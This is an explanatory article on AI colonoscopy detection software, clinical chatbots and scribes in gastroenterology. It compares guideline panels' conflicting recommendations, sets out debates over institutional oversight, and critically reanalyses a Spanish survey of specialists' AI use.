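# Whether AI tools in gastroenterology and similar specialties are used in institutional, validated and auditable ways

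## AI tools in gastroenterology and the three tests of their use

Gastroenterology is the branch of medicine that treats the gut, liver and pancreas. Its specialists now use several kinds of artificial intelligence (AI): software that analyses live video during a bowel examination, chatbots that answer clinical questions, programs that estimate a patient's risk, and tools that write up a consultation. Hospitals buy some of these tools as equipment, but doctors can use some of the others with just a web browser and a personal account.

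*Artificial Intelligence in Spanish Gastroenterology* (Crespo, Enériz et al., 2026) surveyed specialists in Spain and found that most of their AI use took place outside institutional frameworks. It called for "institutional integration of AI under validated and auditable standards", which combines three separate demands: the hospital should supply or approve the tool, someone should have shown that it works, and someone else should be able to check afterwards what it did.

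Each of the three tests matters in practice to a patient having a colonoscopy. The software may mark a growth that the doctor would have missed, or one that would never have done any harm. If a cancer is found three years later, the patient may want to know whether the software was running that day and whether it marked the spot.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a thin, flexible tube with a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining, most of which cause no symptoms. An adenoma is a polyp that is benign at first but can turn into cancer as its cells collect mutations, which takes about ten years on average. The endoscopist can remove it on the spot, so colonoscopy prevents cancer as well as detecting it. Serrated lesions, another group of polyps, can turn into cancer by a different route.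 They are often flat and covered in mucus. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) attributes 20–30% of non-hereditary bowel cancers to them.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* puts the miss rate for adenomas in routine practice at 20% to 26%, and higher for tiny or flat ones. Missed polyps don't appear in the colonoscopy report, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Jain and colleagues give the current American target as 35% in patients aged 45 and over, up from an earlier minimum of 25%.

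A low ADR matters because an adenoma left in place can keep growing. Lemmen, Sluiter-Post and colleagues (2025), in *Patient- and endoscopist-related risk factors and etiological categorization of post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer*, studied 61 patients at a Dutch hospital who were diagnosed with colorectal cancer between six months and four years after a colonoscopy that had found none. They identified a likely cause in 54 cases. In 31, the endoscopist had possibly missed a lesion despite an adequate examination. In 10, the bowel was poorly prepared or the view was incomplete, and in another 10, the endoscopist had probably left part of a growth behind.

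A much larger Polish study followed the patients of 789 doctors after some 486,000 screening colonoscopies. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) reports 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years among patients of doctors who started with an ADR below 26% and improved, against 40.7 among patients of doctors who started below 26% and did not improve. Among doctors who started at 26% or more, improvement made no clear difference (23.4 against 22.5), although the margin of error does not rule out a modest gain, and Jain and colleagues hold that the risk keeps falling above 35–40%. The study was observational, and doctors who improve may differ in other ways from doctors who do not. There is still a good case for raising a low ADR, but the case for raising a high one is unsettled. This matters for any software whose main selling point is a higher ADR.

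ADR is also a crude measure because it counts an examination that finds one adenoma the same as one that finds five. An endoscopist can therefore search less carefully after finding the first, a habit known as "one and done". Across the ten screening endoscopists in the Dutch hospital, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy was associated with later cancers, but the association with ADR was not statistically significant.

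### The tools and how they reach the clinician

Two kinds of software analyse colonoscopy video. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible polyps. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) predicts the type of polyp, which can help the endoscopist decide whether to remove it, since every removal carries some risk of bleeding or of a hole in the bowel wall. NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on treatments and devices. Its *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025) lists ten products relevant to the NHS, all of which offer CADe and four of which also offer CADx. The endoscopist makes the final decision in the intended use of every product. The software usually runs on a unit wired into the endoscopy equipment, so doctors have to get it through their hospital. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Among Gastroenterologists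 in Italy* (Maida, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), half of the Italian gastroenterologists who responded named supply by hospitals as an obstacle.

Anyone can open an account in a minute with ChatGPT or another chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that produces text in answer to text. A hospital may provide its own chatbot, but doctors often use personal accounts. In *AI meets gastroenterology practice* (Kral, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), European gastroenterologists reported using LLMs mainly for education, scientific writing and support with clinical decisions.

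The last of those uses, decision support, can take place inside or outside a hospital's own systems. Traditionally, a decision support program takes in a patient's test results and returns a risk estimate or a suggestion, for instance about how fast a liver disease will progress. A hospital can build such a program into its electronic records and control who uses it. But a doctor who types the same test results into a chatbot also gets decision support, and the hospital may not know about it.

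An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Gross, Shaukat and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Gastroenterology Practice*, a consensus statement from the American College of Gastroenterology, see potential in scribes and in office tools that assign billing codes or prepare requests for an insurer's approval. A scribe is most useful when it can write into the patient's record, so the hospital or clinic tends to be involved in buying it. An error in a draft note matters, even if it looks minor beside a missed polyp, because the next doctor will read the note and may act on it.

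### What CADe does with each video frame

GI Genius, made by Cosmo Intelligent Medical Devices and sold by Medtronic, is the best-documented CADe product. In *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods*, Cherubini and Ngo Dinh (2023) describe how it works. Both work for the manufacturer, so they can explain the design well but are less well placed to judge its performance.

The camera produces 50 to 60 images a second, and each stays on the screen for 17 to 20 milliseconds. When an image enters the unit, a video card splits the signal in two. One copy goes to the monitor unaltered, after a delay of about a millionth of a second. The other goes to a neural network that searches it for regions resembling a polyp and compares what it finds across several neighbouring frames. The calculation takes about 10 milliseconds. If the network finds such a region, the unit draws a marker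 on the next frame. The endoscopist, who steers by the picture, therefore never has to wait for the AI.

Specialists went through recorded colonoscopies frame by frame and drew a box around every visible polyp. The developers trained the network on these labelled images until it could place such boxes itself. Training and testing together used more than 13 million frames.

Little of this is visible in the procedure room. Innolitics' *GI Genius™ Module 300* (2026) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance of the latest American version from May 2026. According to the manufacturer's description there, a blinking green square shows that the system is ready. The screen then looks normal until the software detects something, when a green square appears around the spot and a short sound plays. The endoscopist looks more closely and decides whether to "ignore, biopsy or excise"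 the marked spot, in the words of the *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, a British trial of the device. On versions with CADx, holding the camera steady on the polyp adds a label of adenoma, non-adenoma or no prediction.

False alarms are frequent but mostly brief. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh cite a study in which endoscopists dismissed more than 95% of them without spending extra time. About 1.6 per colonoscopy needed a closer look, which added less than ten seconds in total. Researchers have no common definition of a false alarm, so the rates for different products are hard to compare.

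CADe can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot help with a polyp behind a fold or under residue in a badly prepared bowel. It also does not ensure that the endoscopist removes a growth completely. In the Dutch series, it might have helped in the 31 cases where the examination was adequate, though in some of those the lesion may never have come into view.

### Institutional use

Use of a tool is institutional when the hospital or clinic has supplied or approved the tool, named an owner for it, set a policy on it and trained its users. The owner is the person who must act when the software changes or starts to go wrong. Buying the equipment is not enough, so a CADe unit that arrived with a new set of endoscopes does not meet the definition if no one in the department is responsible for it.

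### Validation

Validation is evidence that a tool does what its makers intend. The steps below are ordered by the strength of that evidence, and each hospital also has to validate the tool locally.

1. Accuracy on stored data. Researchers run the tool on images, videos or written cases to which they already know the answer. García-Rudolph, Hernández-Pena and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the clinical reasoning of GPT-4o*, for example, gave an LLM, since superseded, 18 published gastroenterology cases.
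2. Accuracy on data from other hospitals, where the patients, the cameras and the quality of bowel preparation differ from those in the training material.
3. Effect on clinicians' performance. Researchers compare doctors working with and without the tool, in a randomised trial or in routine care, as in the study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes.
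4. Effect on patients: fewer cancers and deaths, set against extra procedures and complications. More than 40 randomised trials have tested CADe, and none has measured cancers or deaths, according to ESGE's *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy.
5. Local validation. The hospital checks that the tool works on its own patients and equipment and in the hands of its own staff.

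Results on stored data depend heavily on what the researchers count as a success. The first version of GI Genius was tested on 150 recorded colonoscopies containing 338 polyps. It found 99.7% of them if a marker on a single frame is enough. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh also report a stricter count. Five expert endoscopists watched the same clips and noted when they first saw each polyp, and the software had marked 82.0% of the polyps by the time the average expert noticed them. The stricter figure is a better measure of the software's value, since a marker that appears after the doctor has already seen the polyp changes nothing. The FDA record, which also refers to those 150 videos, gives detection rates of 88% for lesions and 60% for individual frames in which a polyp was visible. All of these figures are correct, but a hospital that reads only the 99.7% figure in a brochure will expect too much.

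Testing on still images also makes a tool look better than it would on live video, where many frames are hard to read. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a 2026 review about cancer of the gullet, notes that image collections often leave out the hardest frames, those with blur, bubbles, blood or a half-hidden growth.

Local validation is necessary even after good trials. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why a trial result may not carry over to an ordinary unit: trial patients may arrive with cleaner bowels, trial doctors know they are being watched, and endoscopists differ in skill and in how readily they adopt the software. No single hospital has enough patients to measure an effect on cancer deaths, but each can compare its detection rates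 before and after installation, and can keep measuring them regularly once the tool is in routine use (post-deployment monitoring).

### Auditable use

The use of an AI tool is auditable if it leaves a record that someone else can later check to see which tool ran, what it showed, what the clinician did and what happened next. The record must name the patient and the clinician, and its other contents depend on the tool.

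| | CADe or CADx | Chatbot or decision support | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran | Product, software version, functions enabled, times on and off | Model, version, account, date | Product, version, date |
| What it showed | Time of each marker, any CADx label | Data entered, question, answer | Draft note |
| What the clinician did | Ignored, inspected, biopsied or removed | Accepted, changed or rejected the advice | Edits and signed note |
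| What followed | Laboratory result, complications, later cancer | Treatment and outcome | Corrections, later errors traced to the note |

The record should include the software version because products change under the same name. The second version of GI Genius, trained on more data, marked 86.5% of polyps by the time the average expert saw them, against 82.0% for the first. The record should also include the functions, since European versions can offer CADx while the American clearance covers detection only. It should include times because the endoscopist can turn the markers off. Another FDA record, on the Innolitics site, describes an optional footswitch for this purpose, so a receipt for the unit doesn't prove that the tool was used in a particular patient's examination.

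Until the May 2026 clearance, only the manufacturer used the American unit's data connections, for servicing. Hospitals may now use them to exchange data with background reporting and management programs, on terms the manufacturer sets. The design keeps those programs separate from the detection software, so the connections alone do not give a hospital a log of what the software marked. Such a log would contain sensitive data, and Gross and colleagues ask for chain-of-custody protection, an unbroken record of who has held the data.

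### Two cases

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. In July 2023 a public hospital in Melbourne introduced a CADe system from Olympus and made it available for every planned colonoscopy. When Rao and colleagues later studied its effect, they took the procedures and findings from the hospital's reporting software, but relied on the endoscopy nurses' memory for how often each endoscopist had used CADe. The nurses recalled that two endoscopists always used it, four used it in 50–99% of procedures and one never did. The hospital had supplied the tool, and trials had supported CADe, but it is impossible to tell from the nurses' estimates which of the 105 colonoscopies those four performed after the installation were done with the software's help. Having to group the endoscopists by recollection also weakens the study as local validation.

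Suppose a gastroenterologist uses a personal account to ask a chatbot when a patient with two small adenomas should return for another colonoscopy. The hospital has neither supplied nor approved the chatbot and has no policy on it. Nobody has tested it on this kind of question with this hospital's patients, and a good score on published cases would apply only to the version the researchers tested. The question and answer stay in the doctor's account, and the patient's file shows only the date of the next appointment, so no one at the hospital could check whether the advice was sound.

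## Four views on how AI should enter clinical practice

Doctors disagree about whether it is wrong for a gastroenterologist to ask a personal chatbot for a follow-up date, and whether hospitals like the one in Melbourne should offer CADe in every planned colonoscopy. Their positions fall into four broad groups. The first wants hospitals and medical societies to take charge of AI before its use spreads further. The second would use the tools now and collect the missing evidence along the way. The third opposes routine use until the tools clearly benefit patients. The fourth trusts the individual doctor's judgement and thinks institutional rules are often an obstacle.

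The debate over when to adopt AI is mostly about CADe, because guideline panels have trials of it to interpret. Chatbots, which doctors can use without asking permission, are mainly what people disagree about when they debate hospital rules.

### Institutions first

Crespo and colleagues, who found that most AI use in Spain was outside institutional frameworks, call for "validated and auditable standards". They also want certified training, in modules adapted to different kinds of doctor, and want medical societies to draft the guidelines and accredit the centres that follow them.

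They start from research on why hospitals adopt some technologies and abandon others. On that account, success depends on the organisation's readiness and culture as well as the tool's accuracy, so an accurate tool can fail in a department where nobody has learned to use it. They add that doctors are using AI chatbots without supervision, which carries risks, and that trust between patient and doctor is especially important in a specialty with so many invasive procedures. Hospitals and societies can write standards and certify doctors' training, which individual doctors cannot do for themselves. The conclusion is that AI use should move inside institutions.

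The paper doesn't specify what the standards would contain. Its case for putting societies in charge is weaker than its case for institutions in general. Societies already provide much of Spain's postgraduate training, and most respondents wanted them to lead, but the Spanish gastroenterology society promoted the survey and all the respondents were its members.

In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for doctors, has a similar policy on chatbots and other generative AI. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reprints the AMA's policy that doctors should use such tools only where their practice or hospital has rules for them. Under the policy, doctors should also note in the patient's record any AI use that directly affects care. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, told the AMA that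 hospitals need dedicated committees to give clinicians safe tools. He thinks this can prevent "shadow AI", the use of tools the hospital has not approved.

Henry Bair and Mak Djulbegovic, resident doctors at an American eye hospital, want hospitals to make the safe way of using AI the easy one, because they expect use to "migrate to shadow channels" if the approved route is too slow or too hard to use. They also doubt that a product belongs in patient care if its vendor cannot support tracing what the product did.

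Critics of this view mostly doubt that institutions can do the job in time, and some of its supporters share the worry. Sean Davis, who wants better governance at academic hospitals, writes in *Barriers and How to Address Them* that the most immediate barrier is "the silence of the institution", and that governance structures are too slow for the technology. The guideline panels on CADe raise a different problem. A hospital could supply a tool, train everyone to use it and log every use without the tool benefiting patients.

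### Use now and collect evidence

ESGE's expert panel recommended CADe by 13 votes to 6. In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows NHS hospitals to use six CADe products for four years while the companies gather evidence.

The ESGE majority considered a single patient who has already decided to have a colonoscopy. CADe might slightly lower that patient's risk of cancer, but it may also lead to more follow-up colonoscopies, more anxiety and a higher chance of overdiagnosis (finding a growth that would never have done any harm). The majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and death, so it believed most well-informed patients would want the software switched on. Its recommendation was weak, meaning that many informed patients could reasonably choose otherwise. The recommendation covers screening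 and follow-up after earlier polyps, but not patients with symptoms, and it does not require anyone to collect data.

NICE had a whole health service in mind, and its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The six products raise the ADR.
2. Finding and removing more adenomas could prevent some later cancers.
3. The endoscopist reviews every marker, so the added clinical risk is manageable.
4. Only long follow-up can show the effect on cancer, and use in the NHS can help to provide the data.

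NHS hospitals can therefore use the products for now, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the evidence does not arrive. When the guidance was still a draft, NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs* quoted Dr Chalkidou, who said NICE was allowing use of the tools "because they show real promise" while it gathered details on long-term prevention.

The weakest step is from finding more adenomas to preventing more cancers, as the clinical experts who advised NICE pointed out. The studies that link a higher ADR to fewer cancers date from before AI. The experts thought the doctors in those studies who raised their ADR probably did so through better technique, which brings more of the bowel lining into view. CADe does not change how the doctor steers the camera, so the extra adenomas it finds may not bring the same protection. The experts also worried that the software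 mainly picks up small polyps, few of which ever become cancer. The committee accepted that the effect on cancer was uncertain, so it wanted data collected during use, whereas a more cautious panel would hold back.

Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, objected that NICE was asking for too much. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, the company says its product "clearly meets" the threshold for a full recommendation and points out that NICE had already recommended AI for routine use in stroke. Medtronic has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is fair to ask NICE why the two technologies should face different requirements.

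### No routine use until patients clearly benefit

The BMJ, a British medical journal, convened an international panel of 11 healthcare providers, seven specialists in research methods and three patients. The panel made a weak recommendation against routine use of CADe, which Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues report in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025).

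The panel gave priority to preventing cancer and cancer deaths, which is why patients have colonoscopies. No trial had measured either outcome, so the panel relied on a simulation, which estimated that using the software would lead to 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths and about 635 more colonoscopies per 10,000 patients over ten years. The panel judged the benefit small and very uncertain, but thought the burdens would probably affect many patients. It concluded that most well-informed patients would probably decline the software, according to esanum's *AI is not routinely recommended for colonoscopies*.

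This argument is strong because the extra procedures are more certain than the reduction in cancer. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write a separate American guideline, said in Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* that he was confident AI would lead to more polyps removed and more colonoscopies, but less sure how much it would reduce cancer. The six dissenters on the ESGE panel thought the net benefit was too small to justify the extra surveillance and overdiagnosis.

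This is milder than a call for a ban. Foroutan and colleagues accept that patients and doctors will weigh things differently, and say that individual decisions may be appropriate where a hospital already has CADe. They also promise to revise the guideline if new trials change the evidence. Defenders of immediate use can reply that cancers take years to develop, so waiting for proof means leaving some adenomas in place. But they would be assuming that those adenomas matter, which is the point in dispute.

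The ESGE majority and the BMJ panel therefore disagree on a question of fact: what most well-informed patients would choose. According to ESGE, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about CADe, so both panels had to infer them. A good study that explained the trade-off to patients and asked them to choose would provide direct evidence on this question.

*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025), a letter about the conflicting guidelines, suggests that the make-up of the panels also affected their recommendations. ESGE's panel consisted entirely of clinicians, while the BMJ's included patients and methodologists. This explanation is plausible, but three panels are too few to test it, and the ESGE clinicians disagreed among themselves. If four of the 13 members in the majority had voted the other way, ESGE would have sided with the BMJ.

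The third panel in that comparison, from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), falls between the other two. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against CADe. The panel accepted the ADR as an important stand-in for patient benefit, which brings it close to the supporters of immediate use, but it had very low certainty about CADe's effect on cancers and deaths. Its advice leans slightly towards use, since it says clinicians "should not feel obligated" to use CADe but encourages them to start as the systems improve.

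Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA guideline and was also on the BMJ panel, expects better software to change the balance. In Patient Care Online (2025), she calls the current tools "version 1.0" because they detect polyps that are easy to detect anyway, and asks for a "version 4.0" that helps with the difficult ones. A hospital that accepts this reasoning would judge a product more by which extra adenomas it finds than by how many.

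Larry Kim, then the AGA's president-elect, took no part in writing the guideline. He told GI & Hepatology News (in an article also carried by The Hospitalist, 2025) that "underlying values are critical" when the evidence for a benefit is uncertain, and that other bodies could reasonably decide either way. Doctors in his own practice group can choose to use GI Genius for selected patients or not at all at the affiliated hospitals, and the group has not installed it at its own endoscopy centres.

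For a patient in a room that already has CADe, all three positions allow a discussion and a choice about using it. They differ on the default, and therefore on whether a hospital without CADe should buy it. The dispute was still open in July 2026, when World Endoscopy Organization researchers were surveying endoscopists about how they interpret the conflicting guidelines, according to NZSG's *Understanding Endoscopist Perspectives on CADe in Colonoscopy Guidelines* (2026).

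### Clinicians' judgement first

Doctors who want their own judgement to lead have two separate complaints about institutions, one about speed and one about power.

Critics of slow adoption say patients lose out while committees deliberate. Adam Silverman, a doctor and the chief medical officer of the health technology company ActiumHealth, wrote after an industry forum that health systems spend more time governing AI than deploying it, and called much of this oversight "bureaucratic theater" (Silverman, 2025). He works for a vendor, so hospital approval processes take up his employer's time and money.

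Robert Pearl, a former head of the largest physician group in the United States, makes a stronger version of this argument. He says caution about generative AI might make sense if chronic diseases were well controlled, medical errors were rare and doctors were easy to reach at night. They aren't, so he counts delay itself as a harm. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes waiting does no harm, but it doesn't show that chatbots would improve matters. Pearl's argument also covers patients who use chatbots at home, as well as doctors.

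*Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life*, an opinion essay by a doctor, comes closest to the full view. The doctor puts clinical questions to ChatGPT or to OpenEvidence, a chatbot made for physicians, and finds the answers almost always useful. On rare occasions they are plainly wrong, "which is why I review them carefully before acting". The doctor warns that the biggest mistake now would be restricting such tools too much. A hospital doctor interviewed in KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* does much the same on his phone, keeping the privacy law in mind. He compares it to a "curbside consult", the quick question a doctor puts to a specialist in the hallway. The comparison is persuasive because hospitals have long tolerated such conversations without a policy or a log. The physician Robert Wachter says in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) that he and most of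 the doctors he knows use OpenEvidence.

This argument rests on three claims: present care is poor enough that delay harms or kills patients, a trained doctor can catch a bad answer before acting on it, and institutions move too slowly to help. If these are true, the doctor should be free to decide. Supporters of institutional control mainly reject the second claim. A doctor who reviews each answer carefully will notice the absurd ones, but doctors often ask because they know little about the area, so they may well miss a plausible mistake.

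A different complaint concerns who holds power over medical AI, and those who make it do not always want faster adoption. Tod Stillson, a family physician and entrepreneur, argues in *AI governance in health care* (2026) that the greatest threat to physicians is letting others design medical AI without them. He says hospital consolidation and insurers have already reshaped doctors' authority, and KevinMD's *Why physicians must lead the design of artificial intelligence in health care* (2026) reports that he sees AI as a possible next step in that process. He also thinks the speed at which physicians are adopting AI "should give us pause". He wants doctors to shape the rules, which could still be quite strict. In gastroenterology, Gurneet Bedi of the Florida practice GastroFlorida thinks the bigger disruption may come from AI combining with private equity and hospital consolidation to reshape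 doctors' autonomy, according to Becker's ASC's *Does gastroenterology's AI boom have a trust problem?*

Adam Rodman's experience at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston partly supports this complaint. According to a magazine report reposted by HEAL Security, he was surprised to find that his hospital had set up AI to draft messages to patients on his behalf, and he described some of the drafts as "completely absurd". A spokesperson replied that use is voluntary and comes with training, and that a physician must approve anything the AI produces. The hospital itself provided the tool, but that alone did not guarantee its quality, or even that the doctor knew about it.

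Jennifer Bryan, a doctor who encourages colleagues to learn the technology, puts the idea more gently in the AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room*, saying that physicians should lead a patient's care and "govern the AI". Hospitals could satisfy both her and much of the institutional camp by giving doctors a majority on their AI committees.

### Why views on CADe and chatbots can differ

A rule of "no routine use until proven" is realistic for CADe but much harder to apply to chatbots. CADe does one narrow job with results that researchers can count, and a hospital that doubts its value need not buy it. No single trial can cover everything a doctor might ask a chatbot, and people can still use one that their hospital has declined to buy.

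Rules that suit CADe may fit chatbots badly for another reason. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechTarget that hospitals built their governance for predictive AI, "one use case at a time", and that this governance doesn't work for generative AI. His criticism carries some weight because he runs AI for a large institution.

A gastroenterologist could therefore consistently agree with the BMJ panel on CADe and still consult a chatbot freely, reasoning that CADe tends to lead to extra procedures and a chatbot's answer doesn't necessarily do so. Another could equally want CADe in every endoscopy room now, because dozens of trials support its effect on detection, but want chatbots limited to hospital accounts. The AMA also combines different views. It would limit generative AI to organisations with policies, but it opposes any hospital rule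 that forces doctors to use AI as a condition of taking part.

Even within colonoscopy, recommendations depend on what the AI is used for. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* accepts CADx for describing polyps but not yet for deciding whether to remove them, and NICE limits CADx to research for now.

### Where the views part

The four groups agree on more than their language suggests. Almost no one quoted here wants the software to decide alone, and no one defends a tool that doesn't help patients. They disagree about where AI is used, what counts as proof, whether anyone would notice harm, and who should be accountable for that harm.

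Supporters of institutional control want doctors to use AI inside approved systems, while doctors who consult a chatbot on their phones see little wrong with the present arrangement. The disagreement is partly a factual one about why doctors use outside tools. If they do so because the hospital offers nothing, as Davis suggests often happens, a good approved tool might bring most of them back, but it would not if they prefer their own tools anyway.

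People disagree about what evidence is sufficient. Medtronic considers the existing evidence on CADe sufficient, NICE accepts a higher adenoma detection rate as grounds for provisional use, and the BMJ panel gives most weight to cancers and deaths. The choice among these standards depends largely on whether the extra adenomas that CADe finds would have become dangerous. For chatbots, some advocates rely on their own experience of getting useful answers, which none of the CADe panels would accept as evidence.

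Harm can be hard to notice even for a careful doctor. NICE expects endoscopists to recognise false alarms, but they can't identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient because nobody can tell whether a removed polyp would ever have caused trouble. The chatbot user's impression that errors are rare is similarly limited, since it is based only on the errors the user caught. To address this, Matthew Gold, a doctor, proposed to the AMA in April 2026 that physicians lead regular meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. These reviews would be a lot of work in a unit that runs CADe in every colonoscopy, and for private chatbots the hospital would not know which patients to review.

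People divide slightly differently over who should answer for harm. Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, note that endoscopists currently remain accountable for decisions made with AI. They find this too narrow, because an error can also come from the training data, the design or the way a hospital installed the system. They want developers, hospitals and regulators to share responsibility, with audit trails that record the decisions and what the system showed. In their view, this would not reduce the doctor's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up.

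The AMA would place liability with whoever is best positioned to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. It would hold a hospital fully liable when the hospital's order to use AI keeps a doctor from avoiding harm. By the same principle, if a doctor relies on a personal chatbot account, liability would fall on the doctor and perhaps the chatbot's developer, because the hospital doesn't know about the risk and can't prevent the harm.

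## How much AI use happens outside hospital systems

Hospitals can't manage the risks of chatbot accounts they don't know about, so it matters how many doctors use such accounts for clinical work. Private accounts are hard for hospitals to count, and nearly all the evidence comes from surveys in which doctors report their own use. Crespo and colleagues make the strongest claim about gastroenterology, that most AI use among Spanish specialists takes place outside institutional frameworks. But they didn't ask who had supplied the tools, and the surveys of other doctors that did ask had more mixed results.

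### The Spanish survey

Between February and April 2025, the Spanish gastroenterology society invited its 2,857 members with an active email address to complete an online questionnaire, and only 283 (9.9%) did. Respondents were 45 years old on average, and 56% worked in university hospitals.

Most respondents (87.5%) called AI a transformative tool for the specialty, but fewer (60.2%, or 170 people) used it. Of these users, 80.2% had started within the past year, and fewer than 1% had more than three years' experience. About two-thirds of users used AI at least once a week, including 28.7% who used it daily. Only 18.4% of all respondents had any formal training in AI, and 126 of the 170 users had none.

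Crespo and colleagues then compared frequent users (at least once a week) with everyone else, using a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of frequent use in a group are the number of frequent users divided by the number of other people in it, and an odds ratio of 2 means that these odds are twice as high in one group as in another. The ratio was 2.44 for doctors with AI training, 2.31 for those who expected large benefits from AI, 2.14 for those in university hospitals and 1.89 for those who took part in research. It was 1.36 for each five years younger a doctor was. Sex and ethical concerns made no clear difference.

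The paper overstates how strongly its result on training supports structured courses. Only 52 respondents had training, so the margin of error is wide (1.22 to 4.88), and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether courses led doctors to use AI or doctors already enthusiastic about AI signed up for courses. It also doesn't show whether trained doctors use AI better or are more likely to follow their hospital's rules.

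Respondents said AI was held back by lack of training (61%), ethical and privacy concerns (50%) and the lack of an institutional strategy (46%). Almost everyone who answered the question about training (93.8%) agreed that gastroenterologists need AI training programmes. A third of the 186 written comments raised clinical validation, so concern about whether the tools work is common even in a group that views them favourably.

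### Is Spanish use really outside institutions?

Crespo and colleagues publish their full 51-item questionnaire. No item covers who supplied, paid for or approved the respondent's tools, whether the hospital has an AI policy, or whether anyone keeps a record of use. The closest is the item on barriers, where 46% chose the lack of an institutional strategy. But that item is about what limits AI in gastroenterology generally, so the answers don't show whether respondents' own hospitals have a strategy. Describing their AI use as "outside institutional frameworks" is therefore an inference.

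It is reasonable to infer that doctors are using chatbots outside hospital systems. Four in five users had started within the previous year, mostly without training, and such rapid growth is more likely to come from doctors opening their own accounts than from hospitals buying equipment.

It is harder to reconcile with the paper's finding that automated image analysis was the most common application, at 82.2%, ahead of text assistants (80.6%) and decision support (70.5%). In gastroenterology, image analysis mostly means software attached to endoscopy equipment, which a hospital has to buy. If four in five users really worked with it, most of them used at least one tool that their hospital had supplied. A hospital supplying a tool isn't enough to make its use institutional, and the questionnaire didn't cover the other conditions.

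The 82.2% may also overstate use. For image analysis, respondents chose from five answers: no formed opinion; "No, and I do not consider its use necessary"; "No, but I would like to"; occasional use; and frequent use. Crespo and colleagues don't say which answers they counted as use. If they included the middle answer, "No, but I would like to", the figure includes people who didn't use the software.

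The arithmetic gives some reason to suspect this. No whole number of people out of 170 users comes to 82.2%, but all three percentages fit a group of 129 (106, 104 and 91 people). The 93.8% who wanted training programmes also fits 129, and that question was meant for both users and non-users. If the 129 included a normal share of non-users, it is hard to see how 82.2% of them could have been using image analysis.

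### What a 9.9% response rate allows

Crespo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 66.1% for the share of AI users. An interval of this kind allows for the luck of the draw in a random sample, but these respondents chose themselves. The other 2,574 members could, in principle, all have been non-users or all have been users, which sets the limits for the whole membership:

- lowest possible share: 170 ÷ 2,857 = 6%
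- highest possible share: (170 + 2,574) ÷ 2,857 = 96%

Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone can't show where the true figure lies between them. Doctors interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so the true figure is probably below 60%. If the members who didn't reply used AI half as often as those who did, about 33% of the membership would be users. Crespo and colleagues found no significant difference in participation between regions, but a regionally balanced sample can still over-represent doctors interested in AI.

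### Other surveys of gastroenterologists

Maida and colleagues got a higher response rate in Italy, where 150 of the 320 gastroenterologists and trainees they invited in May and June 2024 replied (46.9%). About half (49.3%) used AI in endoscopy, mostly to detect or classify polyps, and 40% used generative tools such as ChatGPT. Twenty-three people used generative tools for clinical purposes and 38 used them for scientific work. The most common AI in this group was therefore endoscopy AI, which normally comes through a hospital.

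Crespo and colleagues cite the same Italian survey as finding that 72% of specialists value AI and only 18% use it regularly, but neither figure appears in the Italian paper or its tables. They use these mistaken figures to present Spain as ahead of other countries. According to the Italian paper's numbers, at least 49.3% of respondents used some form of AI, and the total could exceed Spain's 60.2% if many of the chatbot users did not also use AI in endoscopy.

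Their British figure is also poorly supported. They write that 61% of British specialists reported routine use, helped by national guidelines and safety standards, but they cite a survey of physicians' attitudes in general. They may have meant the entry just before it in their reference list, a British survey of gastroenterologists and endoscopists led by Kader, but that survey doesn't fit the claim either. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 surveys and listed Kader's among four whose respondents had no experience of using AI in clinical work. Kader's 104 respondents answered between October 2020 and February 2021, and according to Maida and colleagues, 92% of them named the lack of guidelines as a barrier.

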